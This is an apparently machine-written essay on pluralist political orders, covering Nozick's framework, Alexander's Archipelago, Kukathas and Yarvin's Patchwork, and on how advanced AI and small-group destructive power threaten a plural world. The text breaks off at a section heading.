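# Pluralist political orders for a world with advanced technology

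## What a pluralist order is, and why technology puts it in question

In a pluralist political order, many self-governing communities with different values exist side by side, and none rules the others. The philosopher Robert Nozick described one version in the 1970s, and the blogger Scott Alexander later described another, called Archipelago. The idea has a following among people who write about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Ramsahoye (2026) reviewed writing from the communities around progress studies, AI alignment, rationalism and effective altruism, and concluded that Nozick's version was arguably the nearest thing they had to a shared picture of a good society after human-level AI. These communities are small and Ramsahoye is a sympathiser, so the review is evidence only of interest within them.

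In a simple example, three towns lie along one river. The people of Upper Town tan leather for a living. Middle Town is a strict religious community of farmers who stop all work on their day of rest. The people of Lower Town fish, and otherwise live much as they please. Each town makes its own laws, and none can give orders to another.

### Three meanings of pluralism

Value pluralism, a thesis in moral philosophy associated above all with Isaiah Berlin, holds that there are many real values, that they can conflict, and that no single scale ranks them all. On this view, the devotion of Middle Town and the freedom of Lower Town are both worth having, and a person who wants more of one may have to give up some of the other. A value pluralist can still hold that cruelty is wrong in all three towns, and so need not be a relativist.

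Toleration is a policy one state adopts towards people under its law. If the three towns merged into a republic with freedom of religion, the farmers could worship and the fishermen could ignore the day of rest, but one legislature would set the limits for all of them, including whether a town may require its shops to close.

A pluralist order leaves that decision to the communities. Middle Town may require everyone who lives there to observe the day of rest, a rule that a tolerant republic would probably forbid. A pluralist order can therefore contain intolerant communities, and people still disagree about how much intolerance it should allow.

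These positions do not imply one another. A value pluralist may prefer a single liberal state because they think it protects individuals better against their neighbours. Someone who believes in one true way of life may still support a pluralist order, because people disagree about which way that is and fighting over it does more harm than living apart. So the case for a pluralist order does not depend on the outcome of a debate in moral philosophy.

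### The singleton

A world with one power at the top is usually called a singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it controls the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. Upper Town would be a singleton if the valley were the whole world and Upper Town became strong enough to tax the other two, redraw their boundaries and break up any militia they tried to raise.

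The concept of a singleton is much wider than world government. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and even a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another. A singleton could still contain an enormous variety of people pursuing their own goals, and a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions and otherwise go unnoticed.

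So variety alone does not make an order pluralist. Under Upper Town's rule, the farmers might keep their day of rest, but only with Upper Town's permission. This is also a problem for pluralists who want a common authority, a thin shared body above the communities. A river board that only tests the water is not a singleton, but one that can disarm every town and block any rival comes close to being one, even if it uses that power once in a century.

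Bostrom gives reasons both to want a singleton and to fear one. A singleton could end arms races and stop a single state or group from using a decisive technological lead to harm the rest. But he also warns that if a singleton turns out badly, so does the whole civilisation. When there are many states, the damage from one state's failure is limited. Rivals overtake a stagnant country, some of its people emigrate, foreign inventions reach it, and reformers can point to a better example next door. The subjects of a bad singleton would have none of these remedies, and it might use surveillance and other security technology to last for ever.

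In 2005 Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long growth of political units from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. But political units have also split. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, largely because empires broke up. This doesn't refute Bostrom's trend, which concerns new layers above the state, but no such layer can yet compel a great power.

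### Exit, voice and externalities

People who are unhappy with their community have two basic choices, according to the economist Albert O. Hirschman's 1970 book, as described in Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*. They can leave, which is exit, or they can say what should change and try to persuade the others, which is voice. A farmer in Middle Town who has lost his faith could move to Lower Town, found a fourth town with some friends, or stay and argue at the town meeting. Leaving can also improve the community left behind, because its leaders can see from the departures that something is wrong. Voice often takes more effort and nerve than exit. It is a sign of oppression when people can use neither.

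Most designs for a pluralist order rely on exit. The argument is that a community may ask a great deal of its members if they are free to leave. Its weakness is that leaving can be hard. A right of exit does little for a farmer who would lose house and family by moving, or whom no other town would admit.

Exit and voice concern a person's dealings with their own community. An externality is a cost or benefit of one community's actions that falls on others. Suppose tanning earns Upper Town 100 coins a year, but the waste kills fish worth 150 coins to Lower Town. The valley is 50 coins poorer, yet Upper Town has no reason to stop, since it keeps the 100 and pays none of the 150. Lower Town's fishermen have no vote in Upper Town, and if they moved away, they would only lose the river.

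The towns could strike a bargain. If Lower Town paid Upper Town 125 coins a year to stop tanning, each would be 25 coins better off. But somebody has to measure the damage and make sure that both sides keep the deal, which again raises the question of the river board and its powers.

### Extinction risk and existential risk

The damage from a tannery ends where the river does. Some actions could harm every community on Earth, and writers on the subject use two terms for the worst cases. Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out. Existential risk is wider. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defined it as a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. He divided it into four classes:

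- human extinction, before humanity reaches "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible;
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches that level;
- flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches it in a way that is dismal and beyond repair;
- subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches it with good prospects and later loses them for good.

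A tyranny that lasted forever could thus be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one. One of Bostrom's examples of stagnation is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. For a pluralist, then, existential risk includes both the destruction of all communities and their permanent subjection to one power.

The definition favors some ways of life over others. If every community on Earth chose to live like the farmers of Middle Town and never changed course, the result would count as permanent stagnation in Bostrom's scheme, however content people were. He also uses "humanity" in an unusually broad sense, to cover all intelligent life that originates on Earth. If machines replaced human beings, that would not necessarily count as human extinction in his sense, though it would in the ordinary one.

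Bostrom reported in 2012 that people who had studied total existential risk this century fairly typically put it at 10 to 20 per cent, though he added that such estimates rest heavily on subjective opinion. He expected most of the risk to come from human activity, especially future technologies, since humanity has survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years. An existential catastrophe would also affect all the generations that might have followed, who have no say in the choices that create the risk and no way to escape them.

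### How the old barriers are weakening

For most of history the world was plural without anyone designing it that way. Ramsahoye argues that weak technology limited the reach of empires, and points to Tibetan Buddhism in the Himalayas and the people of North Sentinel Island, both shielded from outside interference by mountains or sea. Slow communication had a similar effect, because a ruler whose letters took two months to reach a province had to leave most decisions to someone who lived there. In Ramsahoye's account, modern transport and telecommunications have ended this protection, so one culture can now spread over the whole Earth. Ramsahoye's examples are extreme, because most peoples had neighbours who traded with them and sometimes conquered them. Distance slowed domination more than it prevented it.

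Another barrier, the difficulty of running a very large organisation, remained after the invention of the telegraph and the aeroplane. Its leaders have to pay and supervise their staff, reports lose detail on the way up, and soldiers and clerks sometimes refuse orders. Bostrom listed extra layers of bureaucracy among the likely drawbacks of a singleton.

Automation could remove much of this difficulty. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" as a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work alone for days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies could work together. A government or company with such a system could enlarge its staff by buying computers. It would depend far less on the consent of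 clerks, provided it could control the machines, which nobody can take for granted. Amodei adds that the pace of the physical world might still limit the system.

Some private organisations already have power that extends beyond any one town, so a person who moves to another town may not escape it. The legal scholar Cohen (2025) argues that the owners of the largest technology platforms hold power across borders, partly because their firms now provide basic infrastructure, and that millions and sometimes billions of people cannot avoid the consequences.

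Reports from November 2026 give an idea of how far AI has come. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that during testing the company's newest model solved two open problems in black hole physics, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and in 30 hours put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tracks progress by the "time horizon", the time humans need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50 per cent probability (Fithian, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed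 the length of task that leading models could complete doubling every four months, and the update, which adds much longer tasks, found some capabilities still growing exponentially. However, Fithian found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models are also weaker at tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. AI has nonetheless begun to speed up its own development. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), summarises METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, probably mostly because of AI's contribution to the research. Outsiders cannot check that figure well, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence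 that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

### Small groups with powerful tools

Advanced technology also puts great destructive power within reach of small groups and individuals. Bostrom has developed this danger into what he calls the vulnerable world hypothesis. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, compare biological with nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapons programme needs large installations, some of which satellites can see. A biological attack might need only a small laboratory, a few people and equipment with many innocent uses.

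Lack of skill used to be a further obstacle, but diffusion, the spread of knowledge and tools from those who lead to those who lag, wears it away. Peterson and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, which was among the most sophisticated pieces of malicious software ever made. Once others worked out how it functioned, attackers who could never have built it reused its parts. Amodei fears that AI will similarly put advanced capabilities within reach of unskilled people in biology, the field that worries him most. In a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes, he singles out disturbed and unskilled individuals as those who might gain most from a technology that made mass killing easier. His company, Anthropic, sells such technology, but it acts on this worry by offering its newest model to the public only with strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing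 beneficial work in those fields must apply for the other version.

Surveillance, the obvious remedy for this danger, makes a single ruler more likely. Peterson and colleagues estimate that preventing biological attacks this way would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state does, and they note that existing surveillance has not stopped even the illegal drug trade. Whoever ran a system that worked would know what went on in every laboratory and workshop in the world, and would therefore have much of the first of Bostrom's two powers, the ability to stop any challenge before it starts. Peterson and colleagues look instead for decentralised defences, in which the people doing the monitoring also monitor one another.

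To last, a plural world has to avoid all of these dangers at once, which raises several questions. How do people come to live in communities that suit them, and what happens to those who cannot move? Who can settle a dispute like the one over the tannery without becoming the ruler of both towns? What stops one community, company or machine from dominating the rest, now that being large is less of a disadvantage? What stops one small group from destroying all the others? And if nobody can remove that danger completely, who may accept the remaining risk on behalf of everyone else?

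## Communities joined by choice: Nozick's framework and the Archipelago

The three towns on the river would have less to quarrel about if everyone lived in the town that suited them. Robert Nozick developed this idea in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The rest of the book defends a minimal state, which protects people from violence and theft, enforces contracts and does little else. In the last part, Nozick tries to arrive at the same state by asking what the best possible world would be. Because the best world differs from person to person, he requires a utopia to be the best world for each person who lives in it.

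### Nozick's model

Suppose that Ruth can create a world by imagining it. She chooses its inhabitants, who need not be people who have ever existed, but every rational inhabitant has the same power. Anyone who dislikes the world, including Ruth, may leave for a world of their own, and the inhabitants of that world may leave it in turn. Nozick asks whether people would ever stop moving.

The exercise would end in what Nozick calls a stable world, where none of the inhabitants can imagine another world that they would rather live in and that they believe would last if everyone there were also free to leave. A man might prefer a world in which everybody served him, but it wouldn't last because his servants would leave. Nozick calls a world that anyone may leave an association, and one that holds some people back an "east-berlin". He also bars Ruth from imagining people whose greatest wish is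 to be her slaves, because that would make the exercise pointless.

The definition is circular because it explains stable worlds by comparing them with other stable worlds. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, considers this harmless because one can always spell out the conditions further, even if the process never ends. But a small example suggests a problem. Anna and Ben can imagine only two worlds, and both of them live in each. Anna prefers the first world and Ben the second. If the first is stable, the second is not, because Anna would leave it for the first. Ben then has no stable alternative to the first, so the first is stable, as assumed. Assuming instead that the second is stable leads to the opposite answer by the same reasoning. A stricter definition would call a world stable only if nobody in it could imagine a better one, stable or not. Neither world passes that test, which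 seems right, as Anna and Ben want different things and would do better apart.

### What a newcomer can ask for

The freedom to leave protects people from exploitation. If Ruth made herself absolute monarch, her subjects would all move to a world exactly like hers but without her. More generally, a stable association cannot contain any group whose members would all be better off on their own, because that group would secede. Game theorists use a similar test to define the core of a game, the set of outcomes that no group can improve on by acting on its own.

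The same freedom affects the terms on which people join. An association might produce goods worth 100 without Ruth and 115 with her. It can offer her at most 15, because anything more would leave the other members worse off than before she came. If it offers 8, another association to which she would also add 15 can offer 10 and still gain 5, a third can offer 12, and so on up to 15. The associations cannot collude to keep the offers low, because Ruth can always imagine one more bidder. Economists call the 15 her marginal contribution and explain wages in a competitive labour market the same way.

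Some communities will prefer another rule, such as equal shares. If nine people produce the 100, each gets about 11. If Ruth joins, ten people share 115, so each gets 11.5. She could get 15 elsewhere, so she will probably stay only if she believes in equal shares herself. Nozick allows such a community if everyone in it accepts the principle. He also points out that Ruth may gain more from membership than the others give up for her. For example, she may greatly value her neighbours' company, and they may give up nothing by providing it. This makes it more likely that people will settle somewhere.

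Nozick offers no formal proof that any association would be stable, and he describes a case in which none would be. Suppose that a community of *n* people produces *n*² and shares it equally. Ten people produce 100, or 10 each, and twenty produce 400, or 20 each. Members of any community would be better off in a larger one, so they keep moving. The community also could not pay each member what they add to output. The tenth member adds 19, raising output from 81 to 100, but paying all ten members 19 would take 190. The model therefore favours variety only where size brings limited advantages, and technology may be removing those limits.

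### From imagined worlds to real communities

Nozick's real-world counterpart to the imagined worlds is a set of communities that people can found, join if the members will have them, and leave. He calls the arrangement that makes this possible the framework. He asks the reader to describe one society that would be best for several dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha and Frank Sinatra, and does not believe anyone could. He argues that even if one way of life were best for everybody, nobody knows enough to design it in advance, so it would be better to let people try many kinds of community and abandon those that disappoint them.

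The framework is libertarian, but the communities within it need not be. Nozick thinks a commune may require its members to share for as long as they stay, but a nation may not require the same of its citizens. Members of a small community cannot avoid a neighbour who breaks the common rules, and they may own the land together, whereas citizens of a nation can live by different rules without ever meeting.

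By Nozick's own account, the real world differs from the model in four ways:

- Ruth can imagine as many like-minded companions as she wants, but in reality too few of them may exist to form a community.
- Imagined worlds affect one another only by attracting members, whereas real communities also quarrel and need some way to settle disputes and defend themselves.
- It costs time and money to find out about other communities and to move to them.
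- Some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives so that they will not leave.

These differences matter a great deal to the argument. In the model, people who stay in a community must be content, because they could move to any other they can imagine. Bader points out that real people may stay because they cannot afford to move or because someone is stopping them. Nozick also warns that, since we cannot meet all the model's conditions, meeting as many as possible may not be best, because an arrangement that nearly meets them all could turn out worse than a quite different one.

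Nozick gives a central authority the job of preventing communities from invading and robbing one another, settling disputes they cannot settle peacefully, and enforcing each person's right to leave. He acknowledges that he has not worked out how this right applies in some cases, such as when a community has paid for a young woman's education on the understanding that she would stay and use it there, or when a man wants to leave his family behind or escape punishment for a crime. He does not propose a new way to control an authority strong enough to do its job, saying he has nothing special to add to the existing literature on federations and checks and balances.

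Nozick calls utopians imperialistic if they want to force everyone into their own pattern of life. The framework lets them live by their principles in their own communities but forbids them to impose those principles on others. They can object that this imposes an ideal on them. Bader answers that any arrangement that governs all the communities will displease somebody. He argues that people's wishes about how others should live conflict, so at most, everyone's wishes about their own community could be satisfied at once. This is a good reply to the imperialists, but it gives little support to the minimal state in particular, since Bader himself observes that many states with wider powers also leave room for utopian experiments.

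### The Archipelago and its common authority

Scott Alexander gives the central authority a much larger role. His essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) starts from a problem with the liberal rule that people may do as they like so long as they harm no one. Tobacco advertisements don't directly injure or rob anyone, but they lead more people to smoke. If the state may ban such indirect harms, every faction can claim that its opponents' way of life damages society, which restarts the struggles that liberalism was supposed to end. Alexander would let people who want stricter rules live together under them.

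He imagines a wizard who reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. Conservative Christians found one island, social justice activists another, and believers in unregulated capitalism a third. Each usually has a charter stating its ideals and its form of government, which may be a democracy or an absolute monarchy. The wizard then sets up a common authority, UniGov, with these duties:

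- **War.** The communities pay for a joint military, which stops any of them from invading another.
- **Externalities.** If carbon emissions from some islands threaten others, UniGov makes the polluters stop, by force if necessary.
- **Unwanted influence.** Each community decides how much information it wants from outside. Nobody may broadcast into it against its wishes, or bring televisions to an island that has given up modern technology.
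- **Exit.** Anyone can go to a UniGov embassy and receive free passage to another community. If a community uses the slightest coercion to keep someone, UniGov burns its city.
- **Children.** UniGov enforces strict laws on child-rearing. It also sends a teacher to every community, so that all children learn about the other islands and how to ask to leave.
- **Refuge.** UniGov governs a capital that admits everyone. People who gather enough support can also have a ship to found a new community.
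- **Taxes on leavers.** Parents might move to an island with high taxes and excellent schools, then leave once their children have grown up. UniGov charges such people extra tax, which goes to the old community or, so that refugees need not subsidise their oppressors, to UniGov itself.

Alexander says UniGov does very little apart from its work on children and taxes. But those are large exceptions, and later in the essay he adds redistribution from rich communities to poor ones. UniGov would need an army, a tax office, embassies and teachers on every island, and officials to judge which parents had broken the law.

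One critic objected that the essay is useless as a guide to politics because conclusions about a world with empty islands and a helpful wizard do not carry over to ours. Defenders replied that every model leaves something out, and that this one can still help us judge whether a change such as the secession of an American state would be an improvement. Alexander admits that we lack the unsettled land and offers the Archipelago only as a pure case for comparison. In practice, he would tolerate more separate institutions, such as a conservative Christian law school that a Canadian province was trying to deny accreditation. He would also encourage subcultures, many of them online. In another Slate Star Codex post, he compares running an online community to heading a state in the Archipelago or in a Patchwork, Curtis Yarvin's world of small states run as companies.

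The critic also expected the islands to keep splitting until each held one or two people, because every quarrel or threatened punishment would drive away some people, who could always start again elsewhere. Yet the critic predicted too that people would crowd into large communities for goods that small ones could not produce, and would put up with oppression to get them. These forces would limit each other, and trade between islands would weaken the second, since a small community can buy what it cannot make. But if size brings great advantages even with trade, the critic's second worry is the same as Nozick's case of the community that never stops growing.

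### Kukathas's archipelago

Eleven years before Alexander, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas described an archipelago with a much weaker authority. *The liberal archipelago* (Kukathas, 2003) bases a free society on freedom of association. People may form whatever groups they like, including groups that reject freedom, and may leave them. Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) notes that this resembles the last part of Nozick's book, which Kukathas surprisingly does not discuss.

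Their reasons differ, however. Kukathas starts from conscience and holds that nobody should have to live in a way they believe to be wrong. Norton (2003), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, recounts Kukathas's example of a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia. The fisherman knows little of the outside world and cannot easily examine his beliefs, but he has enough to live on, a family, friends, pride in his skill and a religion that gives his life meaning. Kukathas suggests that he may have an interest in being shielded from challenges to his beliefs. Many liberals would want the state to ensure he could question them, but Kukathas thinks this would force one group's idea of a good life on another.

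In a passage quoted in Fagan's *Escaping the Cultural Context of Human Rights*, Kukathas therefore limits political authority to upholding a framework of law within which people and groups can live peacefully. He explains his distrust of anything stronger in an earlier lecture (Kukathas 2001), which compares two imaginary societies, both founded on the libertarian rule that nobody may start using force against anyone else.

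In the Federation of Liberty, each community keeps the peace with the others and runs its own affairs, however badly it treats its members. Outsiders may broadcast news of a better life, but the community may jam the signal. If someone escapes, nobody has to send them back. A victim may appoint a rescuer, but would-be rescuers may not force their way in to find out who wants rescuing. In theory every community in the Federation could be unfree, and some might practise slavery.

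In the Union of Liberty, no community may take away a person's liberty without their consent, and outsiders may step in to stop it. Someone then has to decide what liberty requires, who has truly consented and when to intervene. That calls for a court with final authority, which Kukathas expects the most powerful groups to capture. He says there is no third possibility and, with some regret, prefers the Federation. He points out that the most libertarian constitution the world had known tried to reconcile freedom with slavery, so a strong union does not guarantee liberty either.

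Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, identify a gap in Kukathas's argument from conscience. They ask why a group whose conscience tells it to stop sin should have to tolerate sinners in other communities, or let its own sinners leave. Kukathas requires both, so his theory must sometimes put toleration above conscience. A liberal can then ask why it should not also override conscience to protect a child.

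### The cost of leaving

The harder it is for members to leave an association, the less power they have in the bidding that Nozick describes, and the worse the association can treat them. If Ruth could have 15 in another association but would lose the equivalent of 10 by moving there, her own association can cut her share to just over 5 and still keep her.

Mises Review quotes Kukathas's reply that "the magnitude of the cost does not affect the freedom." Every choice means giving something up, and a person can decide whether to do so. In an example that Baccarini and Perhat discuss, an employer who raises a worker's wages gives the worker more to lose by resigning, but does the worker no wrong. They respond with the case of Meliha, who hates the life that her closed community allows to women. Nobody would stop her from leaving, but she would probably die on the journey, and if she survived,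 she would have none of the skills she needed to live elsewhere. The comparison with the employer fails because the well-paid worker would give up something good by leaving, while Meliha faces misery outside as a result of how her community brought her up. Fagan adds that a person who leaves needs somebody willing to take them in.

Nozick saw part of the problem, writing that "If you don't like it here, leave" has less force than "don't join", especially for someone with friends and a lifetime's work in a place that has changed. He suggests that people joining a community could insist on a contract that compensates them if it later changes its rules, and use the money to move. This may work for founders and newcomers, but people born there had no chance to negotiate. Alexander's free passage helps them more, though it pays only for the journey and cannot replace a house or a family.

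Alexander doubts that many people would leave. Americans can move fairly easily to Canada or to any of fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, yet few move for political reasons. But he also cites Jews who left Eastern Europe for America, black Americans who left the South, and gay people who moved to friendlier cities. He hopes the threat of departure would restrain oppressors, because a factory owner who loses all the workers to a cooperative down the road will have to treat people better. His examples suggest that exit does more to help some people escape severe mistreatment than to sort everyone else by their values. The evidence about Americans is hard to interpret, though, since they may stay because moving costs too much or because they like where they live.

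Some groups are much easier to leave than others. *Rights of Exit* (2009) observes that churches, universities and families regulate belief and behaviour in ways that would be plainly unjust if a state did the same to its citizens, and that members who complain may be told to "love it or leave it". That answer is fair to someone who can resign from a club and go home, but much less fair to someone on an island where the community owns the houses, runs the schools and employs everyone. Such a community is close to being a state, so the case for letting it restrict its members is weaker.

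### Children and people kept in ignorance

Children do not choose the community they grow up in. Nozick says they must somehow learn what alternatives exist, but he sees why parents might object. A strict community may think it vital that its young people never hear of a place a hundred miles away with complete sexual freedom. Alexander sides with the children and gives UniGov the right to teach them even if their parents object. If the same authority teaches children on every island, the islands might become more alike over time.

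Kukathas sets no such limits on parents. Baccarini and Perhat quote his admission that his order would leave children "at the mercy of their groups" and could include female genital mutilation. He accepts this because he does not want a state to decide what is morally right for people who disagree about it. He also denies that ignorance by itself makes a person unfree. In his example, Fatima lives as a wife and mother in her village and wants no other life. He argues that she is free because she could leave if she chose, even if she does not know that she could.

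Baccarini and Perhat reply with the case of Meghan, a judge who condemns a man because an intelligence agency has hidden some of the evidence from her. She follows her best judgement, but the result reflects the will of those who deceived her. A community that hides the outside world from its daughters does something similar. The comparison is strongest where the elders conceal things on purpose. It is less clear that anyone has wronged the fisherman in Kelantan, who may know little of the outside world simply because he lives in a remote place.

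Norton takes a middle position and would let communities discriminate and restrict speech among their members. But in modern Western countries everyone would have to receive an education, and people who left would need some other way to support themselves. If parents refused a child basic medical care, the state could remove the child.

The philosopher Michael Otsuka goes further, as Baccarini and Perhat explain. In his archipelago, even a theocracy must give its young people the knowledge and skills to leave, and the division into communities must not create unequal opportunities for a good life. Otsuka concedes that this could threaten the survival of illiberal communities, because members who can leave may do so. Baccarini and Perhat conclude that the leaders of such communities will not follow these rules voluntarily, and that only a central state could enforce them. They then ask how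 this would differ from an ordinary liberal state that tolerates a wide variety of groups. One difference might be that adults in Otsuka's communities could still choose to live under unequal laws, but a real right of exit would still require a powerful central state.

### People whom no community wants

Nozick's framework lets people enter a community only if its members agree, and his reasoning about marginal contributions predicts whom they will turn away. If a man would add 12 a year to what a community produces but needs care worth 20, admitting him would leave the others 8 a year worse off. A generous community might take him, but competition gives no community a reason to. Although the model lets him imagine a world that welcomes him, in reality the richest communities, which could best afford to help, may also be the most careful about whom they admit.

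Groups can also use exclusion as a weapon. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes an association whose members shun a family and any white person who refuses to join in. Each member only exercises the ordinary right to choose whom to associate with, but together they can maintain something like apartheid, which some people will have no practical way to escape.

Alexander argues that black communities in the segregated American South would have done better with complete separation, their own governments, reparations, and a strong central power to stop white people from attacking them. He says the segregation that existed lasted only until white people wanted something, and then they took it. He also claims that every black Southerner of the time would have accepted his bargain, but this is a guess. Many might have preferred equal rights where they already lived. His bargain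 also depends entirely on the central power, which would have to protect the weaker communities and make the richer ones pay.

For everybody else, he offers the open capital, which guarantees each person at least one place to go. Neither Nozick nor Kukathas provides this guarantee. But if the other islands can choose their residents and the capital must accept everyone, the old, the sick and the poor are likely to gather there. UniGov would then have to tax the other islands to support them, and those islands would have an interest in keeping the capital unpleasant enough to discourage their own poor from moving there.

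### How strong the authority has to be

Almost every remedy for the weaknesses of exit gives more power to the centre. UniGov must be able to defeat any community, or the right to leave is worthless in the communities where people need it most. An authority that strong meets much of Bostrom's definition of a singleton. Alexander imagines the islanders are proud of UniGov and happy to pay its taxes, but he does not say how it is chosen. The critic who disliked the wizard asked who would control the army and write the school curriculum, and called the result taxation without representation. An elected council would answer that charge, but a majority of the islands could then use it against the rest, which is the capture Kukathas fears.

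UniGov would also have to decide what counts as harm. Alexander invented the islands so that people could stop fighting over whether their neighbours' habits damage society, but they can end up fighting over externalities instead. Middle Town might complain that music from Lower Town carries up the river on the day of rest, and Lower Town that Middle Town's preachers frighten away its visitors. Either could call the other's conduct an externality or an unwanted influence, and UniGov would have to rule. Conduct that only might hurt others is harder still to judge, and Nozick discusses the right to impose such risks earlier in his book.

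Kukathas is right that enforcing a right of exit requires someone with final authority. But his choice between the Federation and the Union overlooks how much the scope of that authority can vary. A court that decides what liberty requires in every part of life can interfere with almost anything. If its duties were limited to a short list, such as checking that every child can read and that no one is locked in, it would have less to interpret and would give less power to anyone who captured it. Norton's minimum comes close to such a list. The communities would still need a way to stop the court from adding to it, and none of the three archipelagos provides one.

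## Sovereign companies and start-up societies, and what the trials have shown

Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer, proposed having no central court or other authority above the communities. In *Patchwork*, a series of four blog posts written as Moldbug (2008), he wanted to replace existing governments with tens or even hundreds of thousands of tiny sovereign countries, each owned by a joint-stock company. *Patchwork, A Reader* (Cave Complex) reprints the posts next to Alexander's essay on the Archipelago. The home page of Yarvin's blog, *Unqualified Reservations*, describes him as the reputed founder of neoreaction, a movement hostile to democracy, and warns readers not to take everything he wrote literally.

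### A country run as a company

Yarvin calls the territory a patch and the company that owns it a realm. Anonymous shareholders appoint a manager, the Delegate. The Delegate has total power, but a majority of the shareholders can dismiss the Delegate at any time for any reason. Yarvin sees no point in dividing that power, because he thinks final authority always rests with some person or group. If a supreme court can overrule the government, he argues, the court is the real sovereign.

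Residents are customers and have no vote. They sign a contract promising to keep the peace, and the realm promises to protect them and let them leave with their property. If they think the realm has broken the contract, they can appeal as far as the Delegate, who may interpret or suspend it. Yarvin would forbid residents to buy shares, since they might vote themselves benefits at the other owners' expense.

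He expects the realm to treat its residents well because its income depends on the value of its land, and people pay more to live where the streets are safe and the courts predictable. He suggests a property tax in which owners set the taxable value of their property but must offer it for sale at that price. At a rate of 3 per cent, a woman who values her house at 200,000 coins pays 6,000 a year. She could declare 100,000 and pay 3,000, but then a stranger could buy the house for half what it is worth to her. The tax therefore falls hardest on people attached to their homes, who also find it hardest to leave. Competition between realms protects residents only to the extent that they can easily move. Like the association that kept most of Ruth's share, a realm can take nearly as much from its residents as they would lose by leaving.

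Residents also have no privacy against the realm. Yarvin imagines a San Francisco that takes everyone's genetic profile and iris scan, tracks every car and fills public places with cameras. In return he promises almost no crime. He also argues that a government nobody can overthrow has no reason to care what people think. But a campaign that persuaded half the residents to leave would cost the owners a lot of money, so the realm would have a commercial reason to silence it.

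### What keeps the borders open

Yarvin admits that a realm that shut its borders would turn its residents into slaves, and he relies on the profit motive to prevent this. He argues that tourists and newcomers would stay away, the trapped residents would work badly, and the land would lose its value. He compares South Korea with North Korea, which was the more industrial half of the country before the war.

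North Korea is good evidence that closing a border makes a country poor, but it is also evidence that the people who closed it can stay in power for generations. Yarvin answers that shareholders, unlike a ruling family, care about the value of the land and would dismiss a Delegate who ruined it. Whether they would do so depends on whether the realm's future income is worth more than what it could seize. Suppose a realm earns 20 million coins a year from its residents, and its owners value a steady income at twenty times the yearly amount. An open border is then worth 400 million to them. If the residents have 300 million that the realm could seize, the owners do better to leave them alone. But if the yearly income falls to 10 million, an open border is worth only 200 million, and the owners gain by seizing everything, even if nobody ever moves there again.

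Only their value as customers protects residents, and that value falls as machines take over their work. A realm that lives off an oilfield or a data centre earns little from its people and loses little when they stop coming. Residents could not rebel either, because Yarvin, who compares them to ants in the Delegate's kitchen, gives the Delegate an army of robots that could massacre any mob.

Some people have no value as customers to begin with. Yarvin concedes that the right to leave is useless to someone no other realm will accept, and asks what a realm should do with adults who cannot earn a living and whom nobody will take in. He proposes turning them into fuel for the buses, says he is joking, and then looks for what he calls a "humane alternative to genocide". He suggests sealing each of them permanently in a cell with a virtual world to live in, though he expects charities to adopt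 most of them first. However much of this is satire, it follows from the design. Alexander's UniGov could at least tax the islands to support a capital that takes everyone, while Patchwork has nobody who could make the realms pay for one.

### Who controls the weapons

Yarvin's argument assumes that the shareholders can dismiss the Delegate, even though the Delegate commands the army. To make this possible, Yarvin proposes fitting every weapon with a lock that opens only with a code. The codes depend on a master key, which the shareholders hold jointly through secret sharing, a cryptographic technique from 1979.

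The simplest version uses a straight line. If the secret number is 7, the line could be *y* = 7 + 3*x*, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. Three shareholders receive one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Countless lines pass through any single point, so one shareholder cannot work out where this line crosses the axis. Two points fix the line, so any two shareholders can recover the 7 together. With a more complicated curve, more shareholders have to cooperate. A realm with 1,000 shares could choose a curve that takes 501 points to fix, so that only a majority could use the key.

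The shareholders must regularly renew the Delegate's authority with this key. If the Delegate turns against them, they authorise a successor instead. Yarvin allows a day for this, and another day or two for the new Delegate to organise the loyal troops, the only ones with working weapons, against the rebels.

The scheme works only for weapons that have the lock. A Delegate has total power over the patch, including its workshops, so one who planned a coup could buy rifles without the lock or order technicians to remove it. Whoever writes the software could also leave themselves a way in. The scheme doesn't help the residents either, because they hold no part of the key.

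### What stops one realm from taking another

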